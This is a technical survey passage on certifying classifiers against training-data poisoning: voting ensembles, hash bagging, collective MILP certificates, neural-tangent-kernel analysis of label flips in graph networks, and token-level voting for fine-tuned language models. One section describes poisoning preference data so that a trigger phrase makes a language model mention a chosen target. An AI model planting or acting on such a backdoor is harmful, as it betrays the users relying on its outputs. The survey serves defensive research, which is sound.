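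SABRE verifies global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs from a region give similar outputs. It doesn't count surviving predictions, but its splits might help RABBit. They could help only from the second layer on, because a universal perturbation leaves every difference in the first layer exactly known.

### Larger networks and single images

All these verifiers work only on small networks. ConvSmall has about 80,000 parameters and ConvBig at most 2.5 million. Banerjee and Singh, as well as Suresh and colleagues, say that their methods, like other deterministic verifiers, don't scale to networks trained on datasets such as ImageNet. Randomized smoothing does scale, but a smoothing certificate based only on q contains no information about which perturbation directions could change a prediction.

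The mathematics would also work for many outputs of a single image. Each pixel's margin would have its own linear bound in the same δ, and the MILP would count the pixels whose labels don't change. It could then detect when changing one pixel's label requires a perturbation opposite to the one needed to change another's, which neither SegCertify nor the Lipschitz certificate can do.

The obstacle is the program's size. For a street scene with a million pixels and 19 classes, it would need about 18 million variables sᵢⱼ, one for each pixel and rival label, and each linear bound could have about three million coefficients. Localized smoothing shrinks its program by giving all the pixels in a cell the same weights. A similar shortcut here would have to replace the bounds of neighbouring pixels with a common, weaker one, losing some of the information about direction.

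## Voting ensembles trained on tampered data

An attacker who poisons the training data by inserting, deleting or modifying examples affects every later prediction. For a fixed list of test points, the training set acts as the single input of a multi-output classifier, so the inequality S ≥ C ≥ N applies too.

It is hard to work out how changing a training example affects a neural network. The usual workaround is to train many models on small parts of the data and let them vote, so that a few tampered examples affect only a few votes.

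### Bagging and partition aggregation

Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a sub-model on each and returns the majority label. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that bagging resists poisoning with any kind of sub-model. In one experiment on MNIST, they trained each of 1,000 sub-models on only 100 random examples. If an attacker tampers with 100 of the 60,000 training images, about 85% of such subsets contain none of them. The certified accuracy against this attack was 91.1%. The proof treats the sub-models as a sample of all possible ones, so, as with randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

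*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) removed the randomness. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, assigns every example to one of G parts, and one sub-model trains on each part. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by G. The result depends only on the example, so tampering with one example can't move any other example to a different part. Inserting or deleting an example affects one sub-model, while modifying an example can affect two, because it may move to a different part.

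An attacker who controls a sub-model can switch its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. A prediction with a lead of d votes is therefore safe as long as the attacker controls fewer than d/2 sub-models. The lead can't exceed the number of sub-models, so no prediction is safe once the attacker controls more than half of them.

Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger guarantees but leaves less data for each sub-model. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 50 parts gave an accuracy of 70.2%, and at least half of the test images were certifiably correct for up to nine insertions or deletions. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and at least half of the test images were certifiably correct for only up to five. The tradeoff is much milder if the attacker can only change labels, because every sub-model can then learn from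 all the images without their labels. In that setting, 1,000 parts gave an accuracy of 89.0%, and at least half of the test images were certifiably correct for up to 392 changed labels.

Graph datasets can be split into fewer parts before each part has too little data. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, dividing the labels of Cora-ML among 281 parts leaves an average of four labelled papers per part to cover seven subjects, even if 40% of the papers have labels. Using only 80 parts already lowers accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. The paper addresses this by generating extra labels within each part.

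Levine and Feizi state that their attacker can tamper with different examples for each test image. Their certified accuracy is therefore a naive count.

### A joint certificate for nearest neighbours

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presented the first poisoning certificate to drop that assumption. The certificate applies to radius nearest neighbours, an old method in which every training example within a fixed distance of a test point votes for its own label.

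If two test points have different predicted labels, each with a lead of five votes, an attacker who can modify three examples can flip either prediction but not both. Each modification can remove a vote for the winning label and add one for the runner-up, so three are enough to overturn one lead. To flip both predictions, the attacker can at best add three votes that count against both points, which cuts both leads to two. Each removed vote had a single label, so it lowers the lead of only one point. Closing both leads would therefore take four removals, and the attacker has only three.

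Grouping test points with different labels in this way raised certified accuracy on MNIST by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned examples. The argument works because each training example counts as one visible vote, unlike the examples used to train a neural network.

### The program for votes

At ICML 2022, Chen and colleagues presented the first collective certificate for bagging in general. They make no assumption about how the sub-models learn, so they must assume that an attacker who has tampered with a sub-model's training data can freely choose that sub-model's vote on each test point.

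The attacker's problem is then to choose which sub-models to control. For partition aggregation, let a_g be 1 if the attacker controls sub-model g, and let tₙ be 1 if the prediction for test point n changes. Let dₙⱼ be the lead of the current label over rival label j, plus one if a tie would leave the prediction unchanged. Controlling sub-model g reduces this lead by cₙⱼg, which is

- 2 if the sub-model votes for the current label,
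- 1 if it votes for some third label,
- 0 if it already votes for the rival.

In a form equivalent to the paper's, the program is:

maximize Σₙ tₙ

subject to Σ_g cₙⱼg a_g ≥ dₙⱼsₙⱼ for every test point n and rival label j,

tₙ ≤ Σⱼ sₙⱼ for every test point n,

Σ_g a_g ≤ r,

with every a_g, sₙⱼ and tₙ either 0 or 1.

The collective certificate is the number of test points minus this maximum. It is tight in the same sense as the 2021 certificate for graphs, meaning that no method that uses only the sub-models' votes and training subsets can guarantee more.

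A small example shows when the certificate helps. Three sub-models label three photographs, and the attacker can control one sub-model.

| Photograph | Sub-model 1 | Sub-model 2 | Sub-model 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| Y | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| Z | cat | dog | cat | cat |

The attacker can change each prediction by controlling either of the two sub-models that vote for "cat", so the naive count is zero. With only X and Y, the collective count is also zero, because sub-model 2 belongs to both majorities. For two photographs, this would be true however the sub-models voted, since any two majorities among three sub-models share a member. With Z included, every sub-model belongs to exactly two of the three majorities, so one photograph keeps its label whichever sub-model the attacker picks, and the collective count is one.

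### Hash bagging

In ordinary bagging, a training example can appear in several subsets, so the program needs a yes-or-no variable for every training example. The problem is also NP-hard, even with a single test point on which all the sub-models agree. In that case, the attacker must find a few examples such that more than half of the subsets contain at least one of them, which is a version of maximum coverage, a known NP-hard problem. Chen and colleagues argue for NP-hardness by rewriting the problem as a binary program, but this shows only that the problem is no harder than such programs.

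Random subsets are also easy to attack. If 50 subsets each contain a fiftieth of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each image appears in one subset on average, but by chance about three images appear in seven or more subsets and about twenty others appear in six. An attacker can affect the training data of more than half of the sub-models by tampering with about five of the most used images.

Hash bagging limits how many subsets an inserted example can reach. If the combined size of the subsets is no larger than the training set, it assigns each example to one subset by its hash value, as partition aggregation does. If the combined size is larger, it uses several hash functions, each of which divides up the whole training set. For example, two hash functions with 20 subsets each produce 40 subsets that each hold 5% of the data. An inserted example then lands in exactly two subsets, one for each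 function.

If each training example is used to train at most Γ of the G sub-models, the attacker needs more than G/(2Γ) examples to control a majority. (The paper prints the number of training examples in place of G.) Hash bagging also makes the search smaller, because the program has one variable per sub-model instead of one per training example.

In the 2022 experiments, hash bagging was about as accurate as ordinary bagging and far more robust. With 50 sub-models on CIFAR-10 and an attack budget equal to 5% of the number of sub-models, certifying each prediction separately covered 2,737 of 10,000 predictions for ordinary bagging and 8,221 for hash bagging. At 10%, ordinary bagging had no certified predictions and hash bagging had 7,268. Switching to hash bagging made a much larger difference than switching from separate to collective certification.

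### Solving the problem in groups

Even with 50 variables for the sub-models, a program that covers thousands of test points and ten labels can take too long to solve. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test points into groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the damage. The sum is a valid upper bound because no single attack can damage a group more than the worst attack on that group.

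The strength of the bound depends on the group size. The attacker may use a different attack for each group but only one within it. Groups of one therefore give the naive count, while a single group containing all the test points gives the full collective certificate. In the example, grouping X with Y and leaving Z alone gives a bound of zero, so even one division can remove the entire gain over the naive count. Computation time grows only in proportion to the number of groups.

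The table shows how many of 10,000 CIFAR-10 predictions each method certified with 50 hash-bagged sub-models. The budget is again a share of the number of sub-models.

| Budget | Naive count | Full program, stopped at the time limit | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,221 | 8,393 | 8,694 |
| 10% | 7,268 | 7,428 | 7,854 |
| 15% | 6,067 | 6,204 | 6,686 |
| 25% | 4,229 | 4,290 | 4,826 |
| 40% | 2,019 | 2,043 | 2,277 |
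| 50% | 39 | 40 | 39 |

With unlimited time, the full program would give a limit on the damage at least as tight as the groups' combined limit. But the solver had only two seconds for each prediction not certified separately, or about an hour for the first row. If a run is unfinished, the certificate must use the limit the solver has proven so far, which was 1,607 changed predictions in the first row. The solver can finish small groups, or come close, and their limits added up to only 1,306.

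Each doubling of the full program's solving time added about the same small number of certified predictions. In tests on CIFAR-10 with the same time limit per prediction, groups of 75 did best at an attack budget of 5% and groups of 175 did best at 35%. With a large budget, an attacker can break nearly every prediction in a small group, so only larger groups show any gain.

The unfinished bounds are rough. At a budget of 45%, for example, the full program certified that 1,037 predictions stay correct but only that 1,034 stay unchanged. Every prediction that stays correct also stays unchanged, so the second figure could be raised to at least 1,037.

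On two smaller datasets with two labels each, the solver finished the full program within 100 seconds. On the one about electricity prices, 20 sub-models and a budget of one gave a naive count of 9,858 and an exact collective count of 9,915. The greatest possible damage fell by 40%, from 142 predictions to 85, but the certified ratio rose by only 0.6 percentage points because so few predictions were at risk.

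### Why voting gains less than graphs do

On CIFAR-10, the gain in the table is at most about six percentage points. On citation graphs, the collective certificate still covered many nodes at budgets where the naive count was zero. This can't happen much with voting ensembles, because an attacker who controls more than half of the sub-models breaks every prediction at once, so both counts reach zero at about the same budget.

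Distant papers in a citation graph have separate receptive fields, but an ensemble's predictions overlap because every sub-model votes on every test point. Any two majorities share at least one sub-model, so an attack on one prediction usually helps against the others.

An attacker who picks sub-models at random can still change many predictions. Suppose 50 sub-models choose between two labels and the attacker controls ten. A prediction with 36 or more votes is safe whichever ten the attacker controls. A prediction with 30 votes can be changed if at least six of the ten voted with the majority, which happens about 65% of the time when the ten are picked at random. Some single choice of ten must therefore change at least that share of all the predictions with 30 votes. Collective certification can certify many more predictions only among those with about 31 to 35 votes, where the attacker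 needs nearly all of the controlled sub-models to come from the majority.

The assumption of full control probably weakens the guarantee more than the naive count does. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels in each sub-model's part an attacker must change before it votes for a given rival. For very wide networks, they get these numbers from certificates that model training itself, then find the fewest label changes that could overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee with ten parts was 219 changed labels, whereas under the assumption of full control no guarantee could exceed five. With 1,000 parts, the median was only 173.

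They certify each test point separately, but their numbers would also fit into a collective program. The variable a_g would become the number of changed labels in part g, and each vote would have its own threshold, like pₙ in the program for citation graphs.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples a training set can tolerate depends on how many clean examples the best learner needs. It shows that, if this is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient sub-models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. That would limit how much any defence could improve on it, but would still leave room for gains like those of Mohgaonkar and colleagues.

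### Language models that vote on each token

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker extended partition aggregation to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They split the fine-tuning data into shards, train a copy of the model on each, and have the copies vote on every token. The guarantees cover only tampering with the fine-tuning data, not with the much larger body of text used for the original training.

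They certify two properties. Stability means that the token doesn't change, which is the usual guarantee for a label. Validity means only that the token doesn't become a particular harmful one. Suppose 20 copies give ten votes to one harmless token, seven to a second, one to a third and two to a harmful token. An attacker who controls two copies can make the second token win. To make the harmful token win, the attacker needs to control five copies and move four votes from the first token and one from the second, which leaves those two with six votes each and the harmful token with seven.

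Their algorithm for this calculation appears to contain a slip. As printed, it returns the harmful token's final number of votes (seven in this example) instead of the number of copies the attacker needs (five). The two numbers agree only if the harmful token starts with no votes.

The collective certificate covers N prompts under one budget of K changed training examples. Let A(K) be the largest share of prompts on which the attacker can make the harmful token win. Then at least N(1 − A(K)) prompts are safe. The printed theorem gives this bound as N·A(K), but the optimization program maximizes the attacker's successes, so the safe prompts are the remaining ones. The stability version counts changed tokens in the same way.

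The guarantee applies to one token position at a time and assumes that the text before it is fixed. The prompts that keep their token may differ between positions, so if 95 of 100 prompts keep their first token and 95 keep their second, only 90 are certain to keep both. Ghitu and Wicker therefore call their collective figures for longer stretches of text a proxy for stability.

In their main experiments, Ghitu and Wicker divided preference data, which teaches a model to favour helpful and harmless answers, into 20 shards. They tested the collective certificate on batches of 100 prompts, although they present it as a tool for conversations. The table gives the share of first tokens certified for OLMo-1B, a small open model.

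| Guarantee | 1 change | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, separate | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Stability, collective | 95.1% | 84.4% | 71.6% | 58.6% | 46.3% |
| Stability, separate with a run-off vote | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Validity, separate | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| Validity, collective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |

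The gains in stability were about as small as expected from the overlap between majorities. The largest was nine percentage points, for Gemma2-2B at five changes. For two of the three models, the collective figure at nine changes was slightly below the separate one. An exact collective count can't be lower on the same prompts, so either the prompts differed or the solver stopped early.

Certifying each prompt separately but adding a run-off, in which the copies vote again between the two leading tokens, helped far more than collective certification did. As with universal perturbations, strengthening the guarantee for each prediction helped more than accounting for the shared attack. It might be possible to combine the run-off with collective certification, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report testing this.

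The collective figures for validity look too high. At nine changes, 45% of the prompts have no separate guarantee. Suppose an attacker picks nine of the 20 copies at random and makes them all vote for the harmful token, with ties counted as successes, as in the program. Among the prompts without a separate guarantee, the hardest to break has 18 votes for one harmless token and two for others. The attack succeeds on that prompt if neither of those two copies is among the nine, which has probability 11/20 × 10/19, or 29%. A random choice therefore breaks at least 13% of all the prompts on average, and the best single attack breaks at least as many. The collective figure should be at most about 87%, but it is given as 99.0%. The same calculation rules out the figures for the other two models.

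A likely cause is a condition in the printed program that contradicts the explanation beside it. The explanation is correct that an attacker gains nothing from copies that already vote for the harmful token, but the printed condition lets the attacker use only those copies. If the code followed that condition, the attacker in the program would be almost powerless.

The separate certificates worked at a larger scale in a test where a model had to choose which of 150 software tools to call. With 500 shards of 100 examples each, the median prompt was safe against 249 changed training examples, or 0.5% of the data. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, because all 500 copies of the model had to run in turn.

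Voting also helped against a real attack that no certificate covered. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen company, person or topic. That much poisoned data reaches all 20 shards, so the guaranteed number of surviving predictions is zero. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%.

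## Flipped labels in the training data of graph networks

Most certificates for voting ensembles assume that an attacker who changes one training example fully controls the sub-model that learns from it. Dropping this assumption requires working out how training responds to changed data. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) does this for attackers who only flip training labels. Its collective program includes the training process itself instead of combining ready-made base certificates, so for infinitely wide networks it computes S, the exact number of predictions that survive the worst attack.

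Graph networks often learn from very few labels, so flipping a single one can greatly reduce their accuracy. On Karate Club, a small social network, the worst single flip lowers the accuracy of a graph convolutional network (GCN) by 50%.

### Training as a kernel method

Suppose there are two classes with labels +1 and −1, and the sign of the network's output f(i) gives the predicted class of node i. The neural tangent kernel of two nodes is

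Qᵢⱼ = E[∇f(i) · ∇f(j)],

where ∇f(i) is the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights, and E averages over random starting weights. It measures how much a small training step that raises the output at node j also raises the output at node i. In an ordinary network, this value shifts during training. The wider the network, the less each weight has to move, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed.

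The kernel depends on the architecture, the node attributes and the edges, but not on the labels, so an attacker who only flips labels can't change it.

Sabanayagam and colleagues assume training with the soft-margin loss, which penalizes outputs that are on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. An infinitely wide network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, that uses Q as its measure of similarity. The SVM gives each of the m training examples a weight αᵢ by solving

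minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ β for every i.

The constant β limits how much any one example can count. The score of a test node t is

pₜ = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢQₜᵢ,

and its sign is the prediction. In effect, each training label votes for its own class, and labels on similar nodes count for more.

### Replacing training with constraints

If the attacker changes the labels from y to ỹ, the SVM has to find new weights α, so the attacker's problem contains a second optimization problem. An MILP can't include that directly. But the SVM's problem is convex, so one can recognize an optimal set of weights without solving it. Let

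gᵢ = Σⱼ ỹᵢỹⱼαⱼQᵢⱼ − 1

be the slope of the objective with respect to αᵢ. The weights are optimal exactly when one of these cases holds for every training example:

- αᵢ = 0 and gᵢ ≥ 0,
- αᵢ is between 0 and β, and gᵢ = 0,
- αᵢ = β and gᵢ ≤ 0.

Under the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, changing any single weight within its range cannot lower the objective. The program encodes these conditions with two binary variables per training example.

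The conditions still contain products of variables. Because ỹᵢ is either 1 or −1, linear constraints can represent the product zᵢ = ỹᵢαᵢ exactly:

−αᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ αᵢ,

αᵢ − β(1 − ỹᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ β(1 + ỹᵢ) − αᵢ.

These constraints force zᵢ to equal αᵢ when ỹᵢ = 1 and −αᵢ when ỹᵢ = −1. The same method handles the products ỹᵢzⱼ in the slopes.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) introduced the kernel approach to poisoning, for attackers who change node attributes. Such changes also alter Q, which creates products of two continuous variables. Linear constraints can't represent these products exactly, so the paper's certificate is only a lower bound. It also covers only one prediction at a time.

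### One set of flipped labels for all nodes

The single-prediction program looks for the labels that push the score of node t furthest towards the other class. If ŝₜ is the sign of the original score, it is:

minimize ŝₜ Σᵢ zᵢQₜᵢ

subject to the training constraints and at most r flipped labels.

The prediction is safe if the minimum is above zero. The collective program keeps the same constraints but adds a variable cₜ for each test node, which is 1 if the node's score has changed sign or become zero, and 0 otherwise. It maximizes Σₜ cₜ. The table compares the two for 20 training labels and 50 test nodes.

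| | Single-prediction program | Collective program |
|---|---|---|
| Programs to solve | 50 | 1 |
| Sets of flipped labels | one for each test node | one for all test nodes |
| Yes-or-no variables | 3m = 60 | 3m + 50 = 110 |
| Solving time per program | seconds to minutes | 4.2 hours on average, up to 3 days |

In the collective program, one set of labels determines one set of weights α, which determines all 50 scores. Both programs are exact, so any difference between their results comes from the attacker having to use the same labels against every node.

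Sabanayagam and colleagues say that trying every possible attack is infeasible beyond one or two flips. That is true if each attempt means training a network, but seems too pessimistic for the SVM. Twenty labels can be flipped in about a million ways, so at a millisecond for each small SVM, checking them all would take less than 20 minutes and would give every collective result for that graph. The MILP becomes more valuable as the number of labels grows, since 40 labels with up to 12 flips give about nine billion possibilities.

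### Results on graphs with two classes

For most of the 2024 experiments, Sabanayagam and colleagues kept only the two largest classes of a graph and used ten training labels per class. The reduced Cora-ML has 1,245 papers, and the reduced Citeseer has 1,239. Polblogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs with no node attributes. The other graphs came from Wikipedia data, citation data or random graph models. The collective certificate covered 50 random test nodes on the real graphs.

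The experiments covered seven graph architectures and an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. The table shows collective certified ratios for the network that ignores edges, the GCN, and SGC (a simplified GCN without the ReLU step). The columns give the share of training labels that the attacker may flip. With 20 labels, 5% is one label.

| Graph | Network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
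|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |
| Cora-ML | SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% | 46.0% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 8.4% |
| Cora-ML | no edges | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 38.8% | 37.6% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Polblogs | GCN | 73.2% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 4.4% |
| Polblogs | SGC | 95.6% | 89.6% | 68.4% | 45.2% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 1.6% |
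| Citeseer | GCN | 65.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 35.6% | 29.2% | 21.6% | 6.8% |

On Cora-ML, the separate certificates cover no prediction of any graph network once the attacker can flip 20% of the labels. The collective certificate still guarantees 43.6% of the GCN's predictions. This gain is much larger than the few percentage points that collective certification added for voting ensembles.

Using the edges generally helps against small attacks, but with 50% of the labels flipped on Cora-ML, the network without edges does best. Adding layers usually reduces robustness. The rankings of the architectures vary between graphs, and some differences are too small to be meaningful. With 10% of the labels flipped on Cora-ML, SGC leads APPNP, another network, by only 0.8 percentage points, while the standard deviations are around ten points.

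All the collective results are for two classes. Sabanayagam and colleagues certified nodes separately for the full Citeseer graph, with six classes and 20 labels per class. The GCN classified 66% of nodes correctly without an attack, but only 10.7% were both correct and safe against one flipped label, and none were safe against two.

### Why robustness stops falling

The certified ratio often barely changes when the attacker can flip between 15% and 30% of the labels. On Polblogs, the GCN's ratio stays at 42.0% throughout this range. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus on several graphs, though they were weaker on Citeseer and absent for some networks on random graphs. Making a random graph denser could produce a plateau, but the network without edges sometimes had one too. The researchers did not establish the cause.

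In a simple model, classes A and B have ten training labels each, and all the weights αᵢ are equal. A test node has similarity 1 to each training node of its own class and 0.5 to each one of the other class, so its own class leads by 10 − 5 = 5. Flipping an A label to B lowers this lead by 2 for every A test node but raises it by 1 for every B test node.

| Flipped A labels | Flipped B labels | Lead at A nodes | Lead at B nodes |
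|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 8 |
| 0 | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Three flips can change any single prediction, so the naive count is zero for three or more flips. But the attacker needs ten flips to change predictions in both classes at once, because the two leads always add up to 10 minus the total number of flips. With three to nine flips, the attacker does best by changing the predictions for the larger class, and all predictions for the smaller class stay the same.

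This would explain why the plateaus tend to lie slightly below 50% and why the GCN and SGC reach nearly the same level on Polblogs. It would also explain the collapse at 50%, where the attacker can make half the labels in each class wrong. Real nodes vary more than those in the model, so some fail earlier. This may be why the decline on Citeseer is steadier.

The model also shows a limitation of giving the attacker full control of a sub-model in a program for voting ensembles. The program then lets the same sub-model vote against A nodes and B nodes at once, even though there may be no set of flipped labels that has this effect.

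### What "exact" covers

The certificate is exact for an SVM with the neural tangent kernel, and therefore for an infinitely wide network with the soft-margin loss. It describes the average over random starting weights, not one particular trained network.

For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Nobody has worked out the constants for these networks, so one can't say how wide a network must be. The program checks only whether a score stays above zero, so a prediction that passes by a tiny margin could still change in the finite network. A sound certificate would require a margin larger than the unknown difference. Sabanayagam and colleagues call the certificate incomplete for networks that aren't wide enough, but the problem seems more serious than incompleteness,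 which normally means that a certificate misses some robust predictions.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* covers networks of ordinary width by dividing the labels among many sub-models, which then vote. Because each sub-model gets few labels, the method first spreads them along the edges, then trains a network on the result and adds its confident predictions as labels. These extra labels depend only on the sub-model's own share of the original labels, so one flip still affects only one vote.

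On the two-class version of Cora-ML, this ensemble had a certified accuracy of 66.5% with 5% of the labels flipped and 36.2% with 10%, compared with 68.7% and 32.6% for the exact method. An ensemble can score higher than an exact certificate because the two certify different models. The 66.5% has a standard deviation of 17.8 points, so these results show only that the methods are roughly equal here. The ensemble certifies each node separately, but it scales to a citation graph with 169,343 papers, whereas the exact program is practical only for a few dozen labels. The ensemble also relies on linked nodes being similar. In tests on random graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class.

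### A shortcut for large training sets

In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a condition under which the hardest part of the exact program disappears. If

β · Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every training example i,

then every αᵢ equals β, whatever the labels are. The slope gᵢ can't exceed β · Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| − 1, which is zero or negative under this condition. Raising a weight therefore never makes the objective worse, so all the weights can go to their upper limit.

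The score then has the same sign as Σᵢ ỹᵢQₜᵢ, so the best attack on a single prediction is to flip the training labels that support it most. If five labels contribute 4, 4, 3, 1 and −2, the total is 10. Flipping the first label lowers it to 2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −6, so changing the prediction takes two flips. Finding the best attack only requires sorting the labels, which takes time proportional to n log n for n training examples. This makes exact certification possible for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

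A small β limits how closely the model can fit its training labels, which may reduce accuracy, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found in cross-validation that accuracy remained competitive. They also certify wide networks trained with a squared-error loss, which correspond to kernel regression. The score of these networks is always a weighted sum of the labels, so sorting works without a small β, but calculating the weights for a full training set takes a lot of computation.

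The networks in these image tests are simple. On CIFAR-10, the certified part is a wide linear network with one hidden layer, and its inputs are features that another network learned without labels. The guarantee has the same limits as before for networks of finite width.

### When more partitions weaken the guarantee

Mohgaonkar and colleagues use this shortcut to calculate how many label flips it takes to change each sub-model's vote in a partitioned ensemble. They measure robustness by the number of flips that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand. On MNIST, using kernel regression with strong regularization, this median was 356 flips for 12 partitions and 82 for 1,200.

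Splitting the data forces the attacker to change more votes, but each sub-model learns from fewer examples, so each vote takes fewer flips to change. With 12 partitions, an attacker never needs to change more than seven votes, so a guarantee of 356 flips means that those votes take at least 51 flips each on average. With 1,200 partitions, each sub-model has only about 50 images. Changing a vote requires at least one flip, so a median of 82 implies that the winning label typically leads by no more than 165 of the 1,200 votes, and the sub-models evidently disagree a great deal.

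The smaller drop on CIFAR-10 between ten and 1,000 partitions also occurred under strong regularization. With weak regularization, the guarantee instead grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. A few flips could then change the vote of even a sub-model trained on many images, so more votes helped. For SVMs with a small β, the number of partitions made little difference on CIFAR-10 until each vote took only one flip to change.

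Sometimes a single partition worked best. On the task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, a single network kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble had dropped to zero. On CIFAR-10, some of a single network's predictions remained certified for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An ensemble with 1,000 partitions can't certify anything beyond 500 flips if each flip is assumed to control one vote.

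The April 2026 work guarantees each prediction only separately. The images whose predictions each withstand 356 flips all keep those predictions under any single attack of that size, but counting them gives only the naive count. The shortcut could also make collective certification easier. With equal weights, every score is a linear function of the flipped labels, so for two classes a collective program would need only one yes-or-no variable per training label and one per prediction. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the program would need 500,000 variables, one for each combination of training image and class, plus more for the predictions. Its linear relaxation would still give a valid bound. Mohgaonkar and colleagues don't report trying this.
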